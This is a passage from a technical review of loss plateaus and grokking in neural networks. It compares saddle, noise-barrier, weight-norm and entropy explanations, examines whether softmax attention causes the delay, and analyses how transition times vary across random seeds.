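All three theories concern simpler networks than transformers, where small gradients through the attention softmax may add to the wait.

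### A barrier crossed by noise

A competing explanation is that the network is stuck at a local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. Without noise, it would stay there. But each update uses only a batch of examples, so its gradient differs randomly from the gradient on the full dataset, and a run of unusual batches can carry the network over the surrounding barrier.

The same mathematics describes chemical reactions driven by heat. The Kramers–Arrhenius law gives the average waiting time τ as:

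ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

Here ΔE is the height of the barrier, τ₀ is a constant and T is the strength of the noise, or temperature. For SGD, T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The wait is very sensitive to T. If ΔE/T is 5, the wait is about 150 τ₀, and halving T increases it to about 22,000 τ₀.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this law on a linear network with three layers and 170 weights. It had to learn two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, under an L2 penalty on its weights. If λ is how strongly the network uses the weaker feature, their theory gives this feature's share of the loss at their main setting as:

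½(0.8 − λ)² + 0.48λ^(2/3)

The penalty creates the barrier. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.001 reduces the error term by about 0.0008 but adds about 0.0048 to the penalty. Using the feature reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty only when λ is larger. With two layers instead of three, the penalty is proportional to λ and there is no barrier, yet the two-weight model above still has a plateau.

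Ersoy and Wiesner trapped the network by first training it with a penalty strong enough to suppress the weaker feature, then lowering the penalty and continuing training. The network went about 5,500 epochs without the feature, then learned it abruptly. It took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both features when both were missing at the start, compared with about 10 epochs from ordinary random weights.

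They then repeated the trapped start with five learning rates and 50 seeds for each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991. They kept the batch size at 64, so the experiment tests only the effect of the learning rate. The fit is also weaker evidence of a barrier than it looks, because if there were no barrier and the escape time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five points would still have an R² of 0.91.

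A bigger problem is that the slope of the line implies a barrier height of 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate only 0.003. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. In the formula they use, however, the correction for these directions is proportional to T. Dividing it by T gives a constant, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

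The calculated value is doubtful too. The expression above equals 0.320 at λ = 0, peaks at about 0.349 near λ = 0.09 and falls to about 0.340 near λ = 0.34. The barrier is then about 0.03, still five times too low. The trapped state would also then have a slightly lower total loss than the state the network escapes to, although Ersoy and Wiesner describe it as worse.

They also produced a curve that looks like grokking, again by starting the network in a trapped state. With only 25 training examples and a much weaker penalty, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. A trapped network can therefore behave this way, but a normal grokking run starts from random weights, and in their main experiment random weights did not lead into the trap.

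Theory also suggests that crossing a barrier should usually be very slow. In *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025) study SGD with a single weight. They prove that if the noise has finite variance and the learning rate ε is small, SGD settles at the bottom of the valley where it starts, provided that the run is much longer than 1/ε steps and much shorter than 1/ε². For ε = 0.001, the upper limit is a million steps, but this is a rough guide at best because the theorem describes the limit as ε goes to 0. They also show that SGD can linger near a point that is not a minimum, especially if the loss is very flat there.

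### Noise in the selector task

The selector task allows a more direct comparison because its networks reach the plateau from random weights. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, networks trained with more noise stayed on the plateau longer. If they had to cross a barrier to leave it, more noise should have helped them leave sooner.

Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 increased the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, a factor of 3.6. At 0.005, the network did not learn the task at all. Smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, also delayed the transition:

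| Batch size | Steps before the transition | Examples processed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Most of the difference in steps arises because a smaller batch contains fewer examples. The smallest batch needed 1.8 times as many examples to reach the transition as the best sizes, and the largest batch was not the fastest by this measure. Steps are still the right unit for testing the barrier account. At a fixed learning rate, the Kramers–Arrhenius law predicts fewer steps with smaller batches, but the network needed 23 times as many.

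Curvature measurements support the same conclusion. For K = 20, Sahasrabudhe found that the curvature during the plateau ranged from about 2.8 to −0.005, depending on the direction. The negative value means that the loss could already fall in some direction, so the plateau was a saddle. After the transition, the lowest curvature was slightly positive, as at a minimum.

The network was also making progress on the plateau. When Sahasrabudhe swapped the selectors between examples early in the plateau, the loss stayed the same, so the network was ignoring them. On average, swapping them began to raise the loss noticeably about halfway through the plateau, which means that by then the network had started to use them. This fits slow growth away from a saddle better than a sudden escape from a state in which nothing changes.

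The two-weight model does not explain the effect of the learning rate either. Near a saddle without noise, a learning rate 6.7 times as high should shorten the wait by the same factor, but these networks did not speed up that much. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to noise repeatedly pushing the weights back towards the partial solution, where the gradients are small. Successive movements of the weights were in almost unrelated directions during the plateau and became closely aligned at the transition, so the weights seem to have wandered until they reached the shallow way down.

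This is plausible but untested. Sahasrabudhe did not measure whether the noise points away from the direction of escape, or test the effect of noise alone. Randomly replacing 20% of the correct answers with other candidates increased the number of examples needed 16-fold, but also made the selector less informative. The optimiser may also contribute. These networks were trained with AdamW, which scales down its updates when gradients are large or erratic, so noise can slow useful movement.

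The measured curvature also shows why the simple theory gives poor numerical predictions here. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001, movement along a direction with curvature −0.005 would take about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, whereas the actual transition took a few thousand.

Most of these results come from a single seed. Runs with three seeds support the effect of the learning rate for K = 20, where the average wait rose from 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003. For K = 5, they showed no clear trend between 0.005 and 0.01. The evidence against a barrier in this task is still good, because it comes from the measured curvature as well as the waiting times.

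### When noise helps and when it hinders

The two accounts can both be correct, but for different networks. Ersoy and Wiesner's network had settled into a state that a penalty kept stable, and it could not leave without noise. The small networks of Löwe and colleagues also never switched without noise. Their situation was similar because a penalty was already holding their colour gates near 0 when colour became useful.

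Most networks with long plateaus start from small random weights and train on tasks that do not change. The networks in Rawal and DeWeese's main experiments left their plateaus without any noise. A saddle is therefore the better default explanation for a randomly initialised network, although strong regularisation could still create a barrier later in training.

Researchers could test whether a network on a plateau is near a saddle or in a local minimum by copying it and training the copy with gradients computed on the full dataset. Without noise, the copy should still eventually leave if it is near a saddle, but stay if it is in a local minimum. The two explanations also differ in how much the length of the plateau should vary between seeds.

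### Shrinking weights and grokking

Neither account explains grokking well, because a network that groks already has a very low training loss when the long delay before it generalises begins. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that this delay is the time the network's weights take to shrink. They measured the size of the weights by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

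When the weights were optimised for the lowest training loss at each fixed norm, that loss was high for small norms and close to 0 above a certain size, giving an L-shaped curve. The test loss of those weights was lowest at an intermediate norm and rose on both sides, giving a U. A network whose norm is too large can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new examples. The training loss then barely changes the weights, but weight decay slowly reduces their norm.

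If weight decay has strength γ and nothing else affects the norm, the norm falls as w₀e^(−γt). It reaches the best value, w_c, after:

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

For a network that starts at twice the best norm, this time is 69 units with γ = 0.01 and 693 with γ = 0.001. Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks that learned to copy another network from 100 examples. When the initial weights were twice the usual size, the time to good test performance was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. Networks whose initial weights were half the usual size generalised quickly with or without weight decay.

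Researchers have also caused grokking on purpose. A network trained on only 1,000 MNIST images, with enlarged initial weights, fitted them quickly but generalised much later. Networks trained on film reviews and molecules showed weaker delays. On an algorithmic task, keeping the weight norm fixed at a small value almost eliminated grokking. These interventions show that the weight norm can control the delay, but not that it always does.

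Later work supports the slow drift but not the exact formula. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that with very small weight decay γ, gradient flow first approaches a solution that fits the training data, then moves along such solutions towards a smaller norm over a time of order 1/γ. The theorem does not establish that the solution with the smaller norm generalises better.

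*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* compares 384 settings on modular arithmetic. The norm shrank steadily during the transition, but the waiting time was proportional to weight decay to the power −0.64, rather than the −1 in the formula. Doubling weight decay therefore shortened the wait by about a third, rather than the half that the formula predicts.

However, generalisation does not require a small norm. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 67 with a new optimiser called WanD, which adds noise and pushes the network away from training losses it has already visited often. The network generalised after about 2,000 steps with hardly any delay, while its norm kept rising to about 175. In a comparison run with the usual AdamW optimiser, they had to hold the norm at 30 to largely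 remove grokking.

This shows that a network doesn't need a small norm to generalise on this task. AdamW could still be slow because it has to shrink the weights, as WanD may reach generalisation by a different route. WanD is also sensitive to its settings, unstable near generalisation and untested outside arithmetic.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also challenges the explanation based on the norm. It separates changes in the norm from changes in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly variation spreads over many directions, and reports that the fall in spectral entropy is the more immediate cause of the delay. The norm would then be at most an indirect cause.

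### The dispute over an entropy barrier

Even if the training loss stays low all the way from memorising to generalising, the route could be hard to find. There might be many sets of weights that memorise, many that generalise and very few in between. Physicists call the logarithm of a region's volume its entropy, so the region in between would have low entropy. A network moving randomly would rarely pass through it, much as someone wandering around a large room would rarely go through a narrow door.

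Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) gave theoretical support to the idea of a barrier in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. In a first-order phase transition, such as vapour turning into water, one distinct state replaces another as the more favourable. They studied networks trained with added noise until their statistics stopped changing, and examined how the result depends on the amount of data, the noise and the network's width.

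With little data, the weights of every hidden unit fluctuate around a state that does not capture the relevant feature of the target. At a critical point, a second state that does capture it becomes equally favourable. Some units are then in each state, like droplets in vapour, and with more data all of them move to the new one. To move between states, a unit's weights have to pass through less favourable values. The calculations cover a cubic function and modular addition, in the limit of very large networks.

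Zhang and colleagues looked for the barrier directly by estimating the entropy of a one-layer transformer for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method gradually forces the network to visit all combinations about equally often. For addition and for x² + y modulo 67, they found no region of low entropy between memorising and generalising. At a low training loss, the weights that generalise occupied a much larger volume than those that memorise.

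One interpretation compares grokking to the slow settling of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly solidifies before its molecules can arrange themselves well, and they then move very slowly towards a better arrangement. On this view, AdamW similarly lowers the training loss so quickly that the network ends up among the rarer weights that memorise. The gradients there are tiny, so the network takes a long time to reach the more common weights that generalise, although no barrier separates the two. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adopts this interpretation and tries to bypass memorisation by swapping parameters at random.

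When Zhang and colleagues fixed the norm at 30, training stayed close to the highest-entropy state and grokking largely disappeared. This result fits the comparison with glass and the weight-norm account equally well.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that their results overturn the claim of a first-order transition. They acknowledge that Rubin and colleagues used different networks and data. The two studies also address different questions. Rubin and colleagues' theory describes a phase transition between networks trained to equilibrium with different amounts of data, noise or width, and it does not predict how long an ordinary training run takes. A map based only on training loss and test accuracy could also miss a bottleneck, because two sets of weights can have the same loss and accuracy and still be far apart, with few good routes between them.

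## Does softmax attention cause the delay?

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the long plateau in the clothing task to the softmax in attention. They reached this conclusion by examining stuck image transformers, then tested it by changing the softmax. Softmax probably does lengthen that plateau, but long plateaus also occur in transformers without softmax.

### Inside a stuck network

The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's activations without changing the network. In a network that had not made the transition, probes could read each digit's class from the attention output in every layer, but not which clothing picture the digits pointed to. In a network that had made the transition, probes could also read that picture's location from every layer.

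Attention in the deeper layers of the stuck network lost some of the information about the digits. The residual connections, which carry each token's content past the attention layer unchanged, restored it. A second kind of probe measured how much data a classifier needs to learn to read each fact. By this measure, the digits were about equally easy to read in both networks, but the location was harder to read in the stuck one.

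Attention maps suggest why. The network needs attention to compare the digits, because they are in different corners and attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In its first layers, the stuck network attended to the clothing and ignored the digits. The successful network attended to the digits in early layers and mostly to the correct clothing picture in later ones.

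The successful network in these comparisons had an attention temperature of 1/3 and the stuck one had the default of 8, so some of the differences between them may come from the temperature itself. Comparing a successful and a failed run at the same temperature would have avoided this problem.

### How attention learns where to look

Attention multiplies each token's content by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The score that one token gives another is the product of the first token's query and the second token's key. The output is the softmax-weighted average of the values:

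Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/τ)V

The query and key weights determine which positions the network attends to, and the value weights determine what information it takes from them. By default, the temperature τ is the square root of the key length, which is 64 in these networks.

In the first layer of the default network, the gradients for the query and key weights were 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude smaller than those for the value weights, or roughly 3 to 10 times smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues explain this by the slope of the softmax. If sⱼ is token j's share of the attention and dⱼ is its score after division by τ, then:

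∂sⱼ/∂dⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

∂sⱼ/∂dₖ = −sⱼsₖ for any other token k

These derivatives form the Jacobian of the softmax. The first is largest, 0.25, when a token has half the attention. It is only 0.0099 when a token has 1% of the attention, as when 100 tokens share it evenly, or when a token has 99%. At 99.99%, it is about 0.0001. When the derivative is this small, changing a score hardly changes the attention, so little of the training signal reaches the queries and keys. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes the same loss of gradient when one score dominates.

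Most attention values in the stuck network were very small, with a few large ones. Attention to the digits was low and even, so Hoffmann and colleagues call the problem "local uniform attention". At epoch 50, most of the gradient they traced to the keys came from the clothing, so training had little signal to move attention to the digits. These gradient maps show how the attention output depends on each part of the image, which is only a proxy for how the loss depends on it.

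Uniform attention alone does not make the gradients vanish. Raising token k's score changes the output by sₖ(vₖ − o)/τ per unit, where vₖ is its value and o is the current output. This is 0 for every token only if all the tokens with any attention have the same value. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022), which Hoffmann and colleagues cite on this point, proves that query and key gradients vanish when attention is uniform and all tokens are identical. The patches in the clothing task differ, so the query and key gradients are small but not 0. This fits the finding that the stuck networks eventually learn with much longer training.

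The size of the gradients also matters less than it seems, because these networks use AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A gradient that is always ten times smaller therefore leads to almost the same update. The digits' small share of the gradient better explains the slow learning. Digits and clothing contribute to the gradient of the same weights, so AdamW cannot increase one contribution without the other.

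### Lower temperatures and NormSoftmax

If evenly spread attention causes the delay, concentrating it should shorten the delay. Lowering the softmax temperature from 8 to 1/3 concentrates attention. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, it raises the first token's share from 56% to 99.8%.

According to *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025), too low a temperature can make training less stable because the gradient through the softmax can grow as 1/τ. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) reports that unstable training and overly concentrated attention occur together. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also tried a schedule they call Heat Treatment, which raises the temperature from 1/3 to 8 over the first half of training.

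Their most effective change was NormSoftmax, which Jiang, Gu and Pan had proposed in 2023. It replaces the temperature with the standard deviation of the current scores, σ, whenever σ is smaller than τ:

softmax(QKᵀ/min(σ, τ))

Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. At a temperature of 8, the first token gets 26% of the attention, barely more than an even share. NormSoftmax would instead divide these scores by their standard deviation, 0.28, which gives the first token 65%. For the image transformers, Hoffmann and colleagues used the variance instead of the standard deviation because it worked better. The variance here is 0.08, which would give the first token about 99%.

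These are the results for ten runs of each version on the main clothing task:

| Version | Runs that made the transition | Average epoch of those runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 40 | 3 | 175 (38) |
| Temperature 13.3 | 6 | 181 (25) |
| Temperature 8, the default | 7 | 207 (47) |
| Temperature 8, rescaled gradients | 10 | 119 (63) |
| Temperature rising from 1/3 to 8 | 10 | 74 (61) |
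| Temperature 1/3 | 10 | 67 (59) |
| NormSoftmax | 10 | 28 (35) |
| NormSoftmax with the rising temperature | 10 | 18 (5) |

The success rate rises steadily as the temperature falls, and a gap as large as 3 against 10 successes would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, though the smaller gaps between 3 and 7 and between 7 and 10 could each be luck. The earlier transitions are stronger evidence. NormSoftmax cut the average from epoch 207 to 28, but the standard deviation of its transition times is larger than their mean, so at least one run must have taken far longer than the rest. The rising schedule did no better than a constant temperature of 1/3.

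The lower temperature and NormSoftmax also made the gradients of the three matrices more equal and increased the contribution of the digits. This is good evidence that slow learning of attention causes much of the delay, but it does not show that the slope of the softmax is responsible.

Lowering the temperature from 8 to 1/3 makes every score 24 times as large after division. Keeping the temperature at 8 and starting with query and key weights that are each 4.9 times as large would produce the same attention. Larger starting weights shorten the plateau in the two-weight model, which has no softmax. NormSoftmax has a similar effect to lowering the temperature, because small query and key weights no longer produce nearly equal shares of attention. Both changes should therefore help even if the main problem were that the query and key weights start too small.

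### Where the fixes fail

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to correct the gradients directly, by rescaling those of W_Q, W_K and W_V in each layer to the same size at every step. All ten runs on the main task then made the transition, but none of the four runs on the variant without fixed positions did. Their explanation for the failures is that rescaling enlarges the whole gradient and leaves the digits with the same small part of it. Since AdamW largely cancels any constant factor in the gradients, the success on the main task may come from smoothing out changes in gradient size over time.

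The other fixes did not work everywhere either. Each entry here gives the number of successful runs out of four and their average epoch:

| Variant | Default | Temperature 1/3 | NormSoftmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour | 4, epoch 92 | 4, epoch 8 | 4, epoch 8 |
| CIFAR indicators | 3, epoch 188 | 4, epoch 77 | 4, epoch 100 |
| Top if above | 4, epoch 14 | 4, epoch 10 | 4, epoch 9 |
| Colour or clothing | 4, epoch 12 | 4, epoch 21 | 4, epoch 11 |
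| No fixed position | 0 | 1, epoch 191 | 3, epoch 229 |
| Digit grouping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low temperature slowed learning in the "colour or clothing" variant, where the plateau was already short. Without fixed positions, NormSoftmax did best, but a gap of three successes in four to none in four arises by chance about one time in seven. Combining NormSoftmax with a low or rising temperature produced only one success in four. The team did not tune the temperature for these variants, so other values might have worked better. The failures at digit grouping suggest that a harder comparison can prevent learning within 300 epochs even when attention is more concentrated.

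### Plateaus without softmax

A plateau can occur without softmax. On the moving-window sum, Gopalani and Hu saw a plateau with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and a longer plateau with softmax attention. This suggests that softmax can lengthen a delay that has another cause.

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) derives such a delay mathematically. The network receives several pairs of x and y, where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and has to predict y for a new x. Each set of pairs uses different weights, so the network has to work them out from the pairs.

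When a single matrix replaces the query and key weights, the network is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the original numbers. The loss has one plateau. As in the two-weight model, its length grows as log(1/s), where s is the size of the starting weights.

With separate query and key weights, the loss can have several plateaus, each ending when the network learns to use another direction of the input. In these networks, an attention head's value, key and query weights each grow at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. The loss also showed one or several drops when Zhang and colleagues added softmax.

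Softmax attention has this mutual dependence as well. The score is a product of the query and the key, so its derivative with respect to the query is the key divided by τ, and the key changes during training. If the key is small, the query's gradient is small however steep the softmax is. Hoffmann and colleagues leave out this effect because they treat the derivatives of the scores with respect to the queries and keys as constants and look only at the softmax Jacobian.

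In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues include all these factors for a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token in random sequences. The gradient on the query weights contains the key weights, the softmax Jacobian and the weights that turn the attention output into a prediction. When all weights start near 0, the embeddings and output weights first learn how common each token is, while the query and key weights barely move. The network then reaches a saddle point, where the query and key weights begin to grow exponentially. Experiments on ordinary text showed similar stages.

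A simpler model separates the effect of softmax from the effect of weights waiting for one another. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, let a network adjust its attention scores directly, so it has no query or key weights. It sees n tokens of d numbers each, and the answer depends only on the last one. If α is that token's share of the attention and w measures how well the network has learned to turn the token into the answer, the last token's score gains on the others at a rate of:

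α(1 − α) × [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(n − 1))]

The factor α(1 − α) comes from the softmax. With 512 tokens and even attention, it starts at about 0.002. But w starts at 0, so the attention gets no signal at first, however large this factor is. The output weights have to start learning first, and they learn slowly because the relevant token makes up only 1/n of the average they receive. As they improve, attention starts to improve too, and each speeds up the other.

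In simulations, the plateau's length was almost exactly proportional to n√d. Repeating the relevant token B times in the input shortened the plateau by a factor of about B, which shows how much evenly spread attention can slow learning. But part of this slowing comes from averaging over many tokens, and would occur with any attention mechanism that starts with evenly spread weights.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Hoffmann and colleagues make. Softmax can lengthen a plateau by weakening the signal to the query and key weights, but it is not the basic reason that transformers have plateaus. We don't know how much of the wait in the clothing task it accounts for. Training the same image transformer with linear attention would help measure this, but they do not report doing so.

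### Numbers, text and handwritten characters

The input in the task with four numbers has only five tokens, including an equals sign. If attention is spread evenly, each token gets a weight s of 0.2, and the softmax slope s(1 − s) is 0.16, not far below its maximum of 0.25. The plateau in this task therefore cannot be due to a weak softmax slope caused by spreading attention over many tokens.

NormSoftmax still seemed to help. All 5 runs succeeded with it, compared with 4 of 5 with the rising temperature and 3 of 5 ordinary runs. Both changes also shortened the delay. The difference in success rate is weak evidence for NormSoftmax, because even if it had no effect, both failures would fall among the ordinary runs about 22% of the time. Some NormSoftmax runs became temporarily unstable after the transition.

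Hoffmann and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with 12 layers, on Wikipedia, and the sudden improvement came earlier with NormSoftmax. They report no average over seeds for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

For in-context learning, the researchers used a small version of GPT-2 and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The network saw images with their labels and had to label a final image. In the test, the characters were new and the labels were arbitrary, so it had to use the examples in its input. NormSoftmax led to higher accuracy on average over four seeds. In one run with ordinary softmax, accuracy jumped little or not at all, which did not seem to happen in the NormSoftmax runs. These results suggest that the method can help outside the clothing task, but the researchers did not measure whether it worked by correcting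 the same gradients.

Later work shows that controlling the size of attention scores does not always end a plateau. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that, in transformers without residual connections, normalising the queries and keys left the training loss stuck near 7.4 from the first few hundred steps. A temperature that varied with the layer's depth brought the loss down to about 2.67. This result does not contradict the image experiments, because query-key normalisation differs from NormSoftmax and transformers without residual connections are unusual.

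Uniform attention sometimes helps. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) fixed a small transformer's attention at one third for each of its three tokens. On addition modulo 113, all ten runs reached 100% test accuracy without the usual grokking delay. The order of the numbers doesn't matter in addition, so the network can average the tokens equally and doesn't need to learn which tokens to attend to. Hampton and colleagues also found that fixed, uniform attention sped up grokking on addition. But when Yildirim trained the network to combine two permutations, where order matters, fixing the attention brought no meaningful speed-up.

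## How much does the timing vary between random seeds, and why?

Changing only the random seed often shifts the time of a transition by tens of per cent, and can determine whether a run makes the transition within its training budget. A useful measure for comparing this spread between tasks is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the transition times divided by their mean.

### The measured spreads

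| Task | Runs | Transition time | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing task, default image transformer (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 7 successes in 10 | 207 ± 47 epochs | 22% |
| Clothing task, temperature 1/3 | 10 in 10 | 67 ± 59 epochs | 88% |
| Clothing task, NormSoftmax | 10 in 10 | 28 ± 35 epochs | 124% |
| Addition modulo 10 (Ootani) | 10 | 320 to 760 epochs | about 26%, estimated from the range |
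| Selector task (*Marginals Before Conditionals*) | 3 in each of 9 settings | averages from 2,183 to 30,300 steps | 22% to 71%, median 31% |
| Grokking in small networks without attention (*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*) | 5 in each of 10 settings | averages from 300 to 13,120 steps | stated median 8%, stated maximum 18% |

These figures are hard to compare because the default image transformer's 22% leaves out the three runs that failed, which may be why its timing seems much more regular than that of the two improved versions. If those runs had made the transition at epochs 400, 700 and 1,100, for example, the mean of all ten would be 365 epochs and the coefficient of variation 79%. The improved versions have no missing runs, so their figures include the slow ones. One slow run could produce the 124%, since nine transitions at epoch 17 and one at epoch 133 would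 give almost the same mean and standard deviation.

The selector figures also leave out failures, because Sahasrabudhe lists only settings in which all three seeds made the transition within 50,000 steps. This excludes the least reliable settings. Three runs are also too few to measure a spread well. Even if the times follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times it.

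The low figures for grokking are less reliable than they look. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* gives a maximum spread of 18%, but one of the ten settings it lists has a spread of 68%. In that setting, four of five runs succeeded, after an average of 350 steps with a standard deviation of 238. In another, all five runs crossed the threshold at step 300, so the spread is 0. The averages suggest that accuracy was recorded only every 100 steps, which is too infrequent to time such early transitions precisely.

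The papers also calculate standard deviation differently. Hoffmann and colleagues give a single successful run a standard deviation of 0, so they must divide by the number of runs. Hampton and colleagues divide by one less than the number of runs, which would raise the 47 epochs in the first row to 50.

The point from which time is measured matters more. Researchers studying grokking often measure the delay between memorisation and generalisation instead of the time since the start of training. Subtracting the same memorisation time from every run leaves the standard deviation unchanged but lowers the mean, so the coefficient of variation rises and can even become useless. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) covers 190 runs on modular arithmetic, with ten seeds at each of 19 network widths. Of these runs, 157 had no delay, 30 had one, and 3 were unresolved after 5,000 epochs. At one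 width, seven of the ten seeds led to a delay, so the seed can determine whether a run counts as grokking.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) studies transformers that grok and fits a decay rate to the period between memorisation and generalisation in each run. Over 13 seeds, this rate has a coefficient of variation of 32%, which is only an indirect measure of how much the timing varies.

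### Failed runs and late runs

Many failed runs would succeed with more training. When Hoffmann and colleagues increased training from 300 to 3,000 epochs, the number of successful runs rose from 4 of 36 to all 36, although the peak learning rate in some of their schedules was a hundred times that in others.

This does not mean that continuing a failed run would rescue it, because the learning rate in these experiments falls along a cosine curve over the planned length of the run. After 300 epochs, a run planned for 300 epochs is at its lowest learning rate, whereas a run planned for 3,000 is still near its highest.

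A run that fails to generalise would not necessarily succeed with more training. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), 177 of 1,000 runs with different seeds ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%. With so many runs, the 95% interval for the success rate is only about 15% to 20%. But we cannot tell from the count alone how many of the other 823 needed more training, how many would never have generalised, and how many had generalised and then fallen back.

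A survival curve can include censored runs without any assumption about when they would have made the transition. The curve S(t) is the estimated share of runs that have not made the transition by time t. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, starts with S = 1 and multiplies S by 1 − d/n each time d of the n runs still under observation make the transition.

Suppose three of five runs make the transition, at epochs 100, 250 and 400. The other two have not done so when the experimenter stops them, one at epoch 200 and one at epoch 500:

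- At epoch 100, one of five runs makes the transition, so S falls to 0.8.
- At epoch 250, only three runs are left, so S falls to 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53.
- At epoch 400, two are left, so S falls to 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27.

The run that ended at epoch 200 is included in the calculation up to that epoch and excluded afterwards. Treating it as a run that would never make the transition would raise the final estimate from 0.27 to 0.4. The method assumes that experimenters do not stop runs because they look unpromising.

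If all runs have the same budget, the curve is the share of runs that have not yet had a transition. For the default image transformer, it falls to 0.3 by epoch 300, where it ends. The median transition time is where the curve crosses 0.5, so these ten runs are enough to estimate the median but not the mean. The area under the curve up to the budget is the restricted mean.

Hampton and colleagues compared two versions of a network seed by seed, subtracting one version's restricted time, min(T, 50,000), from the other's for each pair of runs. In one experiment, they combined each of five seeds for the training examples with each of five seeds for the model, giving 25 runs per version. These runs are not independent, because each seed is used in five of them, so they resampled both sets of seeds to calculate the uncertainty.

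*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits a Weibull distribution to the waiting times of 356 runs, 59 of them censored. In this distribution, if a run has waited t steps, its chance of making the transition in the next step is proportional to t^(k − 1), where k is the shape parameter. The fit gives k = 1.4, so the chance rises by about a third each time the waiting time doubles. The paper's interpretation is that a transition speeds up once it has begun.

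That interpretation is doubtful, because each of the 356 runs has different settings. A Weibull distribution with k = 1.4 has a coefficient of variation of about 72%. The typical variation between seeds is 8%, which would require a k of about 15. The fitted shape must therefore mostly reflect differences between settings that the model does not predict.

### What the theories predict

The two explanations of plateaus, slow growth away from a saddle and noise pushing the network over a barrier, imply different distributions of waiting times. The predictions below are calculations from simple models, not measurements.

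Near a saddle, let m be the network's overlap with the direction it needs to learn. While it is small, it grows exponentially from its starting value m₀, so m(t) = m₀e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. If the loss falls visibly once m reaches size c, the wait is:

T = (1/λ) ln(c/|m₀|)

Suppose m₀ = σZ, where Z is a random number from a standard normal distribution and σ is the typical size of the starting overlap. The logarithm of |Z| has a mean of −0.64 and a standard deviation of π/√8, or about 1.11. The wait therefore has:

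mean = (ln(c/σ) + 0.64)/λ

standard deviation = 1.11/λ

Starting closer to the saddle makes the wait longer but does not change its standard deviation. The coefficient of variation depends only on c/σ:

| c/σ | Calculated coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% |

The model predicts a lopsided distribution, with some very late runs and no very early ones. A run is late by at least 2.3/λ if its starting overlap is a tenth of σ or less, which happens about 8% of the time. To be early by that much, it would need a starting overlap of at least ten times σ, which practically never happens.

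The spread narrows if the network can leave the saddle in several directions. With ten equally good directions, the standard deviation falls from 1.11/λ to about 0.24/λ, because the ten starting overlaps are unlikely to all be tiny.

If the network instead has to cross a barrier, and has the same chance of crossing at every step, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so the coefficient of variation is 100%. The most likely time for a transition is at the start.

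Most of the measured spreads fall within the range the saddle calculation gives. This only weakly supports the calculation, because nobody has measured c/σ in these networks, and some value of c/σ would match almost any spread below about 50%. The prediction of a constant chance is easier to test, and three sets of results count against it.

If the transition in the selector task had a constant chance of occurring at each step, three runs would typically give a measured coefficient of variation of 64% or 79%, depending on which formula Sahasrabudhe used for the standard deviation. Both figures are below the theoretical 100% because three runs tend to understate the spread. Across nine independent settings, a median as low as the measured 31% would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The settings are not fully independent, since they share the same three seeds, but 31% is far below either expected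 figure.

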